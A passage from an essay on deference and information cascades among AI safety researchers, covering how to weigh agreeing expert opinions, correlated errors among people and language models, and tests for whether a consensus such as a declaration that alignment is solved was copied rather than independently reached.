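Iris, who has no opinion of her own, hears only the adjusted forecasts and averages them to get 50%. Half of that average comes from a forecaster she has never heard of, though she thinks she has combined just two people's judgments. With ten colleagues like Ruth and Omar, the forecaster would still supply half of her average. Lewis describes a similar case, in which an average contains "one-and-a-half helpings" of one person's opinion.

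If Ruth and Omar disclose their source and their own impressions, Iris can average the three separate views, 80%, 30% and 10%, to get 40%. She may still deliberately choose to give the forecaster half the weight, which would return her to 50%. Disclosure also helps if the forecaster later finds a mistake and withdraws the 80%, because Iris can then average the other two views to get 20%. Without disclosure, she would have kept the 50%, unaware that anything was wrong.

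Besides the source's name, Iris needs either Ruth's own number or the weight Ruth gave the forecaster. Ruth's 55% could come from an impression of 30% with half the weight on the forecaster, or from an impression of 49% with a fifth.

She may also need to know what evidence each person has. Emrik gives an example in which two equally rational people both start with odds of 1 to 6 in favour of a claim, or about 14%. One then finds evidence that brings her to 2 to 1, or 67%. The other has seen completely separate evidence and says 1 to 2, or 33%. If the first person averaged the two opinions, she would lower hers. But the second person's evidence has tripled the odds, so she should triple her own, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. If both had read the same paper, multiplying would count it twice, and she might need to lower her odds instead.

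Ryan Greenblatt, an EA Forum contributor, states probabilities near his own view to avoid "deference cascades". He also says that deferring would make his range of likely dates for the automation of AI research a bit wider and the median later, while raising the chance of a very early date. Readers therefore learn roughly what he thinks and how much other people's opinions would move him. This is especially useful in his case because others, including Cotra, rely on him. If he had included her forecast in his own, she would have been deferring partly to herself.

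His example also shows the limits of the method, since he can't fully separate his own view from the views of people he has talked to. A commenter on Clarke's post describes how someone can defer without noticing. She may think the technical reasons given for a forecast convinced her, when in fact she trusted the speaker and used the reasons as an excuse. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes another kind of estimate, which accounts for outside-view reasoning and for errors in the person's own model but not yet for what peers believe. Two people who report an independent impression may therefore mean different things.

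Openness can also put people at a disadvantage. In a comment on *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a former mentee of its author describes knowingly deferring without really endorsing it, because social pressure and grantmakers both pushed that way. People who openly disagree with the consensus must be ready to defend their whole argument from scratch, while those who go along with it are held to much lower standards. Someone replied, agreeing that the situation is bad and adding that it makes many of the tools fail, at least when only one person uses them. Kokotajlo suggested in 2022 that effective altruists might not defer more than other groups he had belonged to, such as graduate students and law students, and might only be more likely to say so. He still wanted them to defer less, and their deference on AI timelines particularly frustrated him.

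### Collecting opinions before people talk

Organisers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people for their opinions before they hear anyone else's. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. This goes further than letting junior people speak first, because nobody's first answer can influence anyone else's. If the organiser keeps the first answers, a minister who is later told there is a consensus can check whether it existed before the experts saw the summary.

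The estimation experiments in Zurich and in the online networks followed much the same steps, though without expert panels. Answers converged in both, but only the online groups became clearly more accurate. The results are therefore a good reason to keep the first answers, and weaker evidence that later rounds improve them. Neither study compared private estimates with a discussion that was open from the start, so we can't tell from them how much the private round itself helps.

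People who answer privately may still influence one another's answers if they have already read the same material, as a critic suspected of those who answered the 2026 summit's survey. A better procedure would collect the answers before sending out any reading and record the time of each answer. Even this could not remove the influence of years of conversations and shared forum posts.

Nobody seems to have tested the other practices on AI safety researchers. We don't know whether people who name their sources double count less, whether they can keep an independent impression separate from an adjusted belief for years, or whether followers change their minds when the person they rely on loses a debate. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed an experiment that would be a good start. Researchers would state their probability for a claim, see the probability given by an expert, a specialist in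 another field or a layperson, and then answer again. The organisers could compare the change with what a careful reasoner would do. They could also test the effect of disclosure by telling only half of the participants where the second person's number had come from.

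## What makes agreement independent

If researchers name the people they rely on, outsiders can see who followed whom, but they still have to judge how much evidence each follower's agreement adds. A follower may have checked the argument before accepting it, in which case her agreement is some evidence that the argument is sound. Even two researchers who have never spoken may make the same mistake because they both read the same paper.

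### What a follower adds

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a layperson should do when experts disagree and most of them are on one side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru, since they always give the same answer he does, but someone who has already heard his opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

Call the leader X, the follower Y and the claim H. A listener who learns that both believe H should multiply her odds by the product of two fractions, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

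P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

The upper fraction measures how much evidence the leader's opinion provides on its own, and the lower one measures how much the follower's opinion adds. The lower fraction is 1 for a blind follower, such as each of the four researchers who copied the first one's answer, because a copied answer adds no evidence.

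A follower who copies only some of the leader's opinions can still add no evidence. Someone who adopts 40% of his opinions at random accepts his true and false claims at the same rate, so her fraction is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the leader when he is right than when he is wrong.

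Suppose the leader answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and has just said yes. The value of a follower's agreement then depends on how she treats his answers:

| The follower | Agrees if he is right | Agrees if he is wrong | Her agreement multiplies the odds by | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| Copies 40% of his answers at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 70% |
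| Catches half of his errors | 100% | 50% | 2 | 82.4% |
| Catches half of his errors, but also rejects a fifth of his correct answers | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 78.9% |
| Ignores him and is right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 84.5% |

Agreement from the follower who catches half of the leader's errors is nearly as strong evidence as agreement from a colleague who worked alone. It would be stronger evidence if she caught more than 57% of the errors and never rejected a correct answer.

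Goldman describes two ways a researcher can avoid repeating a leader's mistake. She can run her own experiment without consulting him. Or she can start from his reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and accept his claim only after answering them.

Researchers can agree often and still be independent in this sense. Two researchers who work separately, and are each right 70% of the time, will agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, because both respond to the truth. They lack independence if one's answer still depends on the other's once we hold the truth fixed.

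The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent in this sense unless we have evidence otherwise, and then simply count them. Goldman disagreed, replying that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, and that an outsider can reasonably believe this without knowing who it was. He was more willing to presume partial independence among scientists who can be expected to criticise each other's work.

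The larger side may therefore have the weaker case. Suppose a hundred researchers say yes because they copied one colleague, and three others separately conclude no. If each of the four who judged the question themselves is right 70% of the time, the odds are 5.4 to 1 in favour of no.

#### Followers who choose well

David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's rule against counting such followers does not always hold. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's overview of the debate, explains his objection with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people repeat a forecaster's prediction of a cold day because they know his record. They may be bad at forecasting the weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so their trust in him is a reason to believe the prediction.

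A follower who adopts a leader's opinion without looking at the question can still add evidence, because her deference is evidence that the leader is a good judge. Suppose a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. If the leader says yes, the listener should be 70% confident that the answer is yes. Suppose also that the follower knows the leader better, and would adopt the opinions of 80% of good judges but only 20% of useless ones. If she adopts the leader's opinion, the listener should become 80% confident that the leader is a good judge, which raises the probability of yes to 82%.

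This example is compatible with Goldman's formula. A leader who is right is more likely to be a good judge, so a follower who prefers good judges is more likely to agree with him when he is right, even though she is distinguishing between people rather than claims. Coady's objection is still useful because the guru story makes this kind of evidence easy to overlook.

But even if a thousand followers had each assessed the leader separately, they could only establish that he was a good judge, so the probability of yes could not exceed 90%. Their choices would be much weaker evidence if most of them had chosen him because he was already popular. Good judges are also harder to identify in AI safety, where nobody has a record like the weather forecaster's.

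Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that the number of experts who agree can matter even when they depend on one another. As Alves and Posselt explain, she distinguishes beliefs that rest completely on one source from beliefs that rest on it only in part. Suppose two specialists read the same new book and accept its main claim. Both depend on the book, but each has also compared it with what she already knew. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one of them.

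Lackey also distinguishes how someone acquired a belief from what now supports it, so a newcomer who heard a claim from her mentor and later confirmed it herself is not a mere follower.

The two specialists can still make the same mistake. If the book contains a faulty measurement that neither can detect, both will repeat the error, however carefully they read.

### Errors with a common cause

Calling opinions independent may mean that nobody copied anyone else, or that one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, similarly distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. An outsider can treat researchers' opinions as separate evidence only if their errors are unrelated, which a ban on copying can't guarantee.

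The best-known argument for trusting large groups depends on independence. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Results of this kind are called jury theorems.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), object that voters on the same question rarely meet the independence condition, even if none of them influences another. They usually share evidence, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that votes are independent once we hold fixed everything that affects several voters together, including the available evidence. Under their assumptions, large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

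Suppose researchers read the same published experiments and then vote in separate rooms. On five questions in six, the experiments point the right way and each researcher is right 80% of the time. On the remaining questions, the experiments are misleading and each researcher is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each is right 70% of the time, but the majority does much worse than it would if their errors were unrelated:

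| Researchers voting | Majority is right if errors are unrelated | Majority is right if they share the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 83% |
| 601 | over 99.99% | 83% |

Adding voters beyond about 25 hardly improves accuracy, because the majority is almost always right when the experiments are right and wrong when they mislead. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the votes, since about 80% of a large group agree in both. Even if all 601 researchers gave the same answer, the odds that they were right would be only 5 to 1, slightly lower than if two researchers with unrelated errors agreed.

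Shared evidence is often a good thing. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they use the same observations and laws, and it would be worrying if they disagreed. Careful readers of sound evidence ought to reach the same conclusion, but a second reader doesn't add a second set of evidence. Weatherson (2021) notes in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that we can't work out what two experts' opinions are worth together until we know how the experts are related.

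#### Three estimates of the same trend

In 2026, three organisations published similar estimates of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

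The three estimates seem to depend heavily on one collection of tasks and one set of human completion times, though someone who saw only the numbers might count them as separate measurements. The Institute's figure is a doubling time for METR's 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The other two figures also appear to come from METR's trend.

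The teams may choose different models and dates, or fit the trend differently, so their agreement still suggests that those choices don't matter much. But comparing their estimates can't establish whether METR's tasks are easier to automate than ordinary work of the same length. If they are, all three estimates may misrepresent how quickly AI is becoming useful in ordinary jobs.

In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the original data showed an eightfold rise in task length over a year, the doubling time would be four months. Lowering the final value by 20% and leaving the first unchanged would reduce the rise to 6.4-fold and lengthen the doubling time to about 4.5 months. Three teams working from the old data would all have made the same error and still agreed with one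 another.

The three estimates came out after this correction, but any flaw METR has not yet found could affect all three. A similar result from a team that wrote, timed and scored its own tasks would be much better evidence than a fourth analysis of METR's data.

#### The same AI assistants

Researchers who use AI models to check their reasoning may share errors even if the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked their wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

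Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar errors. But the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures. A researcher who uses one company's model to check another's answers may therefore catch fewer errors than she expects.

Suppose each of two assistants misses 30% of the serious errors in arguments about AI safety. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of the errors get past both. If the second assistant misses two-thirds of the errors that the first one misses, 20% get past both.

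Kim and colleagues studied the models' answers rather than users' beliefs, and the models available in 2026 are more capable than the ones they tested. The effect on researchers' opinions also depends on what they use an assistant for. A researcher who asks whether a safety argument is sound may well adopt the assistant's opinions about alignment, but she has little reason to if she only asks it to tidy her graphs. A popular assistant could give the same bad advice to much of the field, whereas a mentor can influence only a few newcomers at a time.

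### When a consensus counts as knowledge

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), considers how someone who can't check a claim can tell whether expert agreement is a good reason to believe it. He thinks that person should ask what best explains the agreement. The experts may know that the claim is true, but they may also have been lucky, shared a bias or chosen to hide their differences.

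In one of Miller's examples, leading geneticists presented a united front in a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation, although they disagreed considerably about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the question, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller considers knowledge the best explanation when three conditions hold together, and treats each as a matter of degree:

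- The experts share standards of evidence and mean much the same thing by the claim.
- Different kinds of evidence appear to support it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for example in their employers, sources of money and backgrounds.

He does not require unanimity. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them do is only about 0.6%, so a few dissenters don't prevent a field from having a consensus.

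#### Shared standards and varied evidence

Miller illustrates the need for shared standards with the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Delegates could sign its final document partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" could be interpreted in different ways. A declaration that alignment was solved would have the same weakness if its signatories held different ideals of alignment.

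People don't have to interpret everything alike, however. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics to make predictions. Miller would say they have a consensus on the theory's testable content but not on its interpretation.

He argues that a pattern seen through several types of microscope is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them. He therefore prefers to require varied evidence rather than independent people, as Goldman does. People who never speak may still use the same method, and collaborators may produce better evidence by dividing up the task. Goldman's formula can account for much of this, since a colleague who catches errors adds evidence even if she started from someone else's results.

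Evidence in AI safety may be less varied than it looks. Audits, studies of internal workings and tests of monitors are different methods, but if they all use today's models, they depend on the same assumption that more capable systems will behave similarly.

Miller requires only that the evidence *appear* to agree, because scientists have no single accepted method for weighing different kinds of evidence. But the experts must not have ignored or suppressed evidence against the claim. Outsiders may be unable to check this when AI companies keep important results private.

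#### Social diversity

Varied evidence may not be enough if everyone who produced it had the same interest in the outcome. Miller imagines that population studies and chemical tests all indicate that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that we then learn tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence is still varied, but commercial influence is now a plausible explanation of the agreement.

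Funding may influence researchers' conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to test more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove bias. Still, a claim that a commercial AI system is safe would be more convincing if researchers with no financial connection to its maker had reached the same conclusion.

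Different influences can also push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A 1954 paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were the cause. Standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics could cure. Miller argues that these separate factors kept the consensus going. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to help overturn the consensus, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

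The ulcer case is awkward for anyone who relies on diversity, because people with quite different interests may still agree on something false. Miller responds by looking at both the evidence and the people. He accepts that even a consensus that meets all his conditions may be wrong.

#### Objections to Miller's conditions

In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller discusses Jacob Stegenga's objection that social diversity isn't necessary in itself. Stegenga argues that experts should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria and use rigorous methods that limit personal interpretation. Diversity often helps with the first two, but he thinks too much of it could make interpretation harder to limit. Miller replies that people from different backgrounds are needed to keep one another's interpretations in check. His reply seems stronger in AI safety,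 where so much depends on judgment, than in a field with well-tested methods.

Others have objected that good science came from groups that excluded women and many ethnic minorities. Miller accepts that diversity is a matter of degree, but thinks such groups may have overlooked better theories. His condition is also hard to apply, because people can differ in many ways and someone has to decide which differences matter. For a signed announcement about alignment, differences in employer, funder and research training probably matter more than differences in personal habits such as smoking.

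Luca Gasparri objects that Miller lists signs of a trustworthy consensus without explaining how people's beliefs and trust in one another combine to produce it. The omission matters because two communities could look equally diverse even if most people in only one of them had adopted their opinions from the same leader. Those people's different employers and backgrounds would make them look more independent than they were.

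A minister would also find some of the conditions much easier to check than others. She could find out who employs and funds the researchers, but she might need years of training to judge whether their evidence was really varied. Miller notes that laypeople avoid this difficulty under accounts based only on social facts, while accounts based only on the evidence make the consensus redundant. His own account avoids both extremes, but it requires her to trust somebody's assessment of the evidence. If that person belongs to the community whose agreement she is evaluating, she may be relying on the same judgment twice.

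## How to test whether an agreement was copied

A minister who can't judge the technical evidence herself can still ask how researchers came to agree about it. Seven tests could help her staff find out. The tests require different records, and any of the tests can mislead, so her staff shouldn't rely on a single result.

### Tracing a claim to its sources

The most direct test is to trace a claim back through its citations to the original data. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations that bore on it. He recorded whether each citation supported the claim and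 whether each paper had its own data.

He compared ten papers with experimental data. Four supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supporting ones, so other authors were leaving out unwelcome data and not simply favouring a famous group.

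Greenberg then counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. About 63% of them ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. The reviews contained no new data on the claim, but they made it look far better supported. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, 40 chains lead from those papers to the experiments. If ten more papers each cite all ten, they add 400 chains, but there are still only four experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold.

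The claim also became stronger as authors repeated it. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the claim, and eight contained such distortions.

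Tracing citations shows how a claim spread, but not whether it is true, and Greenberg ran no experiments to test the claim. Many authors may never have heard of the contrary data, since no review mentioned them. Greenberg therefore called the case only "possibly" an information cascade. The method is also slow, because someone has to read every paper and decide what each citation means. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would link each claim directly to its supporting data, so that people could share the work of building citation networks.

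In AI safety, many claims spread through forum posts and conversations that leave no citations. The minister's staff could still ask each supporter of one claim which results persuaded her, then find out who produced those results. This wouldn't require mapping the whole field.

### Who worked with whom

Author lists are much easier to obtain than reasons. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used author lists to study claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene. They could check the direction of each published claim against results from a separate research programme, which had used robots to test thousands of drugs. Their main analysis covered 2,493 claims that several papers supported.

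For each claim, Danchev and colleagues measured how much the papers' author lists overlapped. If two papers have five authors each and share two, there are eight different authors, so the overlap is 2/8, or 25%. The social independence of a claim is one minus the average overlap across all pairs of its papers. They applied the same calculation to the papers' methods and references. They also measured centralisation, which is low when everyone has written a similar number of papers on a claim and high when a few people have written most of them.

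| Feature of the research behind a claim | Odds of replication at the highest level, compared with the lowest |
|---|---|
| Independence of authors | 6.31 times |
| Independence of methods | 6.30 times |
| Independence of references | 5.53 times |
| Centralisation | 0.36 times |

If claims from the least centralised groups replicated 75% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.36 would mean that claims from the most centralised groups replicated 52% of the time, about as often as guessing the direction would succeed. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the other features' effect. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

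Papers that shared authors also agreed more often. They reported results in the same direction 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. An outsider who judged claims by how consistently papers agreed would therefore have trusted them too much, because some of the agreement was between papers by the same people.

The study doesn't prove that centralisation makes findings less reliable, since tightly connected groups may also choose different subjects. We also don't know whether the relationship holds in AI safety, where no robot can check hundreds of claims about systems more capable than people. A low overlap in authors can be falsely reassuring, because two researchers who have never written a paper together may still have taken the same opinion from the same mentor. The minister's staff would therefore need to compare mentors, employers and funders as well as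 authors.

### Correlated errors

If researchers have answered many questions whose answers are now known, we can check whether they tend to get the same ones wrong. The correlation between two people's errors, r, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and often a remarkably small number. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) credits them with an algebraic formula for correlated experts. In the simplest case, everyone is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. The effective number of N judgments is then

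N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the errors of two averages. If each estimate has an average squared error of 1, the average of N estimates has an average squared error of (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, and the average of k independent estimates has an average squared error of 1/k. The effective number is the value of k that makes these two errors equal.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 5 judgments are worth | 50 are worth | 600 are worth | Limit (1/r) |
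|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Fifty judgments with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated judgments can't raise that number above about 3.3. Asking 550 more researchers would therefore help much less than finding a few whose mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's.

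Several teams have recently measured error correlations in panels of language models that grade other models' answers, where an answer key makes errors easy to count. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were unrelated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still did better than any single grader. Correlated errors therefore justify less confidence in a panel, but they don't justify relying on only one of its members.

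The result depends on the questions and the answer key. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between graders of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, where another AI model had written the reference answers. Even a panel of unlimited size would be worth about 2.0 independent graders on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

A high correlation doesn't prove that anyone copied. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders. The models' families, prompts and training seeds did not fully explain their shared errors.

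The formula can also give the wrong weight to a unanimous vote, because it describes the accuracy of an average. The researchers who voted in separate rooms after reading the same experiments had an error correlation of about 0.24, so the formula treats 601 of them as equivalent to 4.2 independent judges. But their unanimous vote gave odds of only 5 to 1, about what 1.9 independent judges would provide.

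The formula can also undercount independent judgments. If 45 of 50 researchers copy one colleague and the other four judge for themselves, the average correlation is 0.84 and the effective number is 1.2. But if all 50 agree, their agreement counts as five independent judgments, because the four and the colleague each reached the same answer separately. An outsider who knows who copied whom should count those five people instead of using the formula.

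### Predicted agreement

When there are no past answers to score, organisers can still ask people what they expect others to say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) suggests choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, researchers can ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others will say yes. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they can see why others would get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority. The average prediction therefore overestimates how many people will say yes. Since more people say no than predicted, no is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

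Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Majority voting can do badly because it counts shared knowledge once for every voter. For example, professionals who valued artworks all knew that expensive works are rare. When a work was worth $100,000, each professional had about a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time.

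Suppose 35 of 50 researchers say privately that an alignment technique will work on more capable systems, and 15 say it won't. Those who say yes predict that 90% of the group will say yes, and those who say no predict 75%. The average prediction is 85.5%, but only 70% said yes. Yes was less common than predicted, so the method's answer is no. This result is a good reason to ask the dissenters what they know, since they disagree despite understanding how popular the other side is, but it isn't enough reason to adopt their answer.

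The method doesn't detect copying. In the simplest model behind it, each person has separate private evidence. If 49 researchers copied one colleague and everyone knew it, they would all correctly predict unanimity, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. AE Studio's survey suggests a similar difficulty, since alignment researchers predicted their colleagues' opinions quite accurately.

Prelec and colleagues warn that the method can only find the answer best supported by the evidence people have, so the chosen answer may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. They also warn that someone could help her preferred answer win by dishonestly predicting that few people will choose it, though organisers can discourage this by rewarding honest answers and accurate predictions. Organisers must also collect the predictions before a public declaration shows everyone how the others voted.

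### Asking for reasons

Someone who has thought about a question can usually explain her view as well as name the experts she agrees with. The minister's staff could interview researchers separately and ask each one what her strongest argument is, which results she has checked herself, what the best objection to her view is and what would change her mind. If ten people give detailed answers and worry about different weaknesses, they probably aren't all repeating the same forum post.

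This test is easy to misread. People may give identical reasons because they have all checked the same good proof, or different reasons because each is repeating a different argument from the same long essay. Someone can also learn the arguments after adopting the conclusion, as Benson-Tilsen did with decision theory. A conversation is better than a written form because anyone can now ask an AI model to write a detailed case for almost any opinion, but it favours articulate people over those with good judgement.

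An interviewer can ask a researcher how much her confidence would fall if her main argument turned out to be wrong. Suppose she is 95% confident that a technique will work and says her main reason is a study of models' internal workings. If she would still be 94% confident without that study, it has multiplied her odds by only about 1.2. The interviewer should then find out whether most of her confidence comes from other evidence or from a colleague's opinion.

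Having discussed the question with others shouldn't count against a researcher. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Separate small groups then discussed the questions and agreed on answers. Combining four groups' answers gave a more accurate result than combining the individual answers of thousands of people. These groups could exchange arguments, whereas participants in many earlier experiments on social influence saw only each other's choices. However, the groups' answers would have been much less independent if one persuasive person had visited them all.

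### Timing and small pieces of news

Dates can show whether people changed their minds after a leading voice spoke or after new evidence appeared. But leading voices often respond to news that others have also seen, which made the sudden agreement on slowing AI in 2026 hard to explain.

The test works better if people receive the evidence at different times. Suppose a company shows a test result to 20 outside researchers in March and publishes it in June, and a leading voice calls the technique safe in April. If the 20 change their minds in March and everyone else in June, they are probably responding to the result. If everyone else changes their minds in April, they had only the leader's opinion and any reasons he gave to go on. Even then, public statements are an imperfect guide, since some people may have changed their minds months before they said so.

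Another check is how researchers react to a small amount of contrary evidence. In the cascade that Ann and Bob started, the odds in favour of yes were only 3.05 to 1, so one contrary result from a test that is right 90% of the time would reduce the probability of yes to 25%. If eight researchers had reached the same answer independently, the odds would be about 880 to 1, and the same result would leave the probability of yes at about 99%. Researchers who abandon their view after one such result probably had little evidence for it, unless the result exposed a fault that all their earlier evidence shared.

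Researchers who don't react at all may still have failed the test. They may have counted the same evidence many times, or they may be keeping quiet to protect their reputations. Greenberg points out that contradicted claims may persist in medicine, even though cascades should in theory collapse quickly. In the citation network he studied, nobody published a refutation of the critical data, and most authors didn't cite those data.

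It is therefore better to ask researchers, before an important experiment, to write down how much each possible result would change their estimates. If the result is bad and their estimates don't change, they will have to explain why.

### People who arrived on their own

People who reached a view before they met a community can't have copied it from the community. In an EA Forum discussion of intellectual diversity, one contributor argued that most people had come to AI safety through Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and so were likely to make correlated mistakes. The contributor also thought insiders often treated newcomers as not worth talking to until they accepted certain basic premises.

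A researcher who had worked at OpenAI replied that they had started on AI safety before reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that they knew about MIRI but didn't like its approach. Their background was in numerical algorithms, which have to work despite small errors. They thought many of the older arguments needed some repair to allow for such errors, but didn't think the repair was especially hard. This is better evidence for those arguments than another admirer's approval, because someone with different training looked for faults and found ones that could be fixed.

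But the same researcher had begun to think about safety in detail only when they started working with people in the field, and had learned a great deal from them. They had not held developed views of their own for long before spending months talking to Paul Christiano. Interviewers should therefore ask not only when a person joined the field, but also what they believed at each stage and whom they had already talked to.

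Counting only the outsiders who joined the field can also mislead. If 100 outsiders examine an argument and ten find it convincing, those ten may join the field while the other 90 return to their own subjects. Each of the ten can truthfully say that nobody told her what to think, but the minister's staff would have to find some of the 90 as well to learn what outsiders think of the argument.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argues that a community also selects which arguments people find and spread. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and a community has found eight on one side and two on the other because most of its members were looking for arguments on the first side. A careful newcomer could check all ten known arguments, find them sound and agree with the majority without deferring to anyone. She would still be misled, and in the interviews she would look like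 an ideal independent judge. The same could happen inside a company that pays a hundred people to show that its system is safe and three to show that it isn't. One remedy is to pay capable people to look for the missing arguments.

#### An attempt to measure cascades

In March 2019, members of LessWrong posted a series of questions about "info-cascades", with a prize pool of up to $800, to find out how serious the problem was. In *How large is the harm from info-cascades*, they asked for a way to quantify damage such as bad career choices, mistaken research directions and wasted grants. In another question, they asked how common and how large cascades are in academia and other communities that try to make intellectual progress. The organisers expected sizes to vary enormously and suggested Greenberg's study as a starting point.

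LessWrong's *Information cascades* lists 42 comments on the general question and 12 on how to respond to cascades, but only two each on their harm and on their distribution across fields. The organisers arranged to pay for at least one answer, about evidence from forecasting, but nobody seems to have produced the estimates they wanted. The amount of work required may explain this better than the questions themselves do, since Greenberg had to search 766 papers to study one claim about one disease.

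### Fifty researchers declare that alignment is solved

Suppose 50 well-known researchers sign a declaration that alignment is solved, meaning that developers can now stop AI systems more capable than people from pursuing goals of their own. All 50 are sincere, and a minister has to decide how strongly their agreement supports the claim.

Her staff should first ask how many people the organisers invited. If alignment isn't solved, but each of 600 researchers has a 30% chance of wrongly believing it is, about 180 of them would be willing to sign, and the organisers could easily collect 50 signatures. If the organisers invited only 50 people, chosen before anyone knew their opinions, and all 50 signed, the declaration would be much stronger evidence.

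The staff should request these records:

- the list of everyone invited, including those who refused or didn't reply, and the dates of the invitations and signatures
- each signatory's dated opinions from before the first draft, including any private survey answers
- the experiments each signatory relied on, with the data and any unpublished results that point the other way
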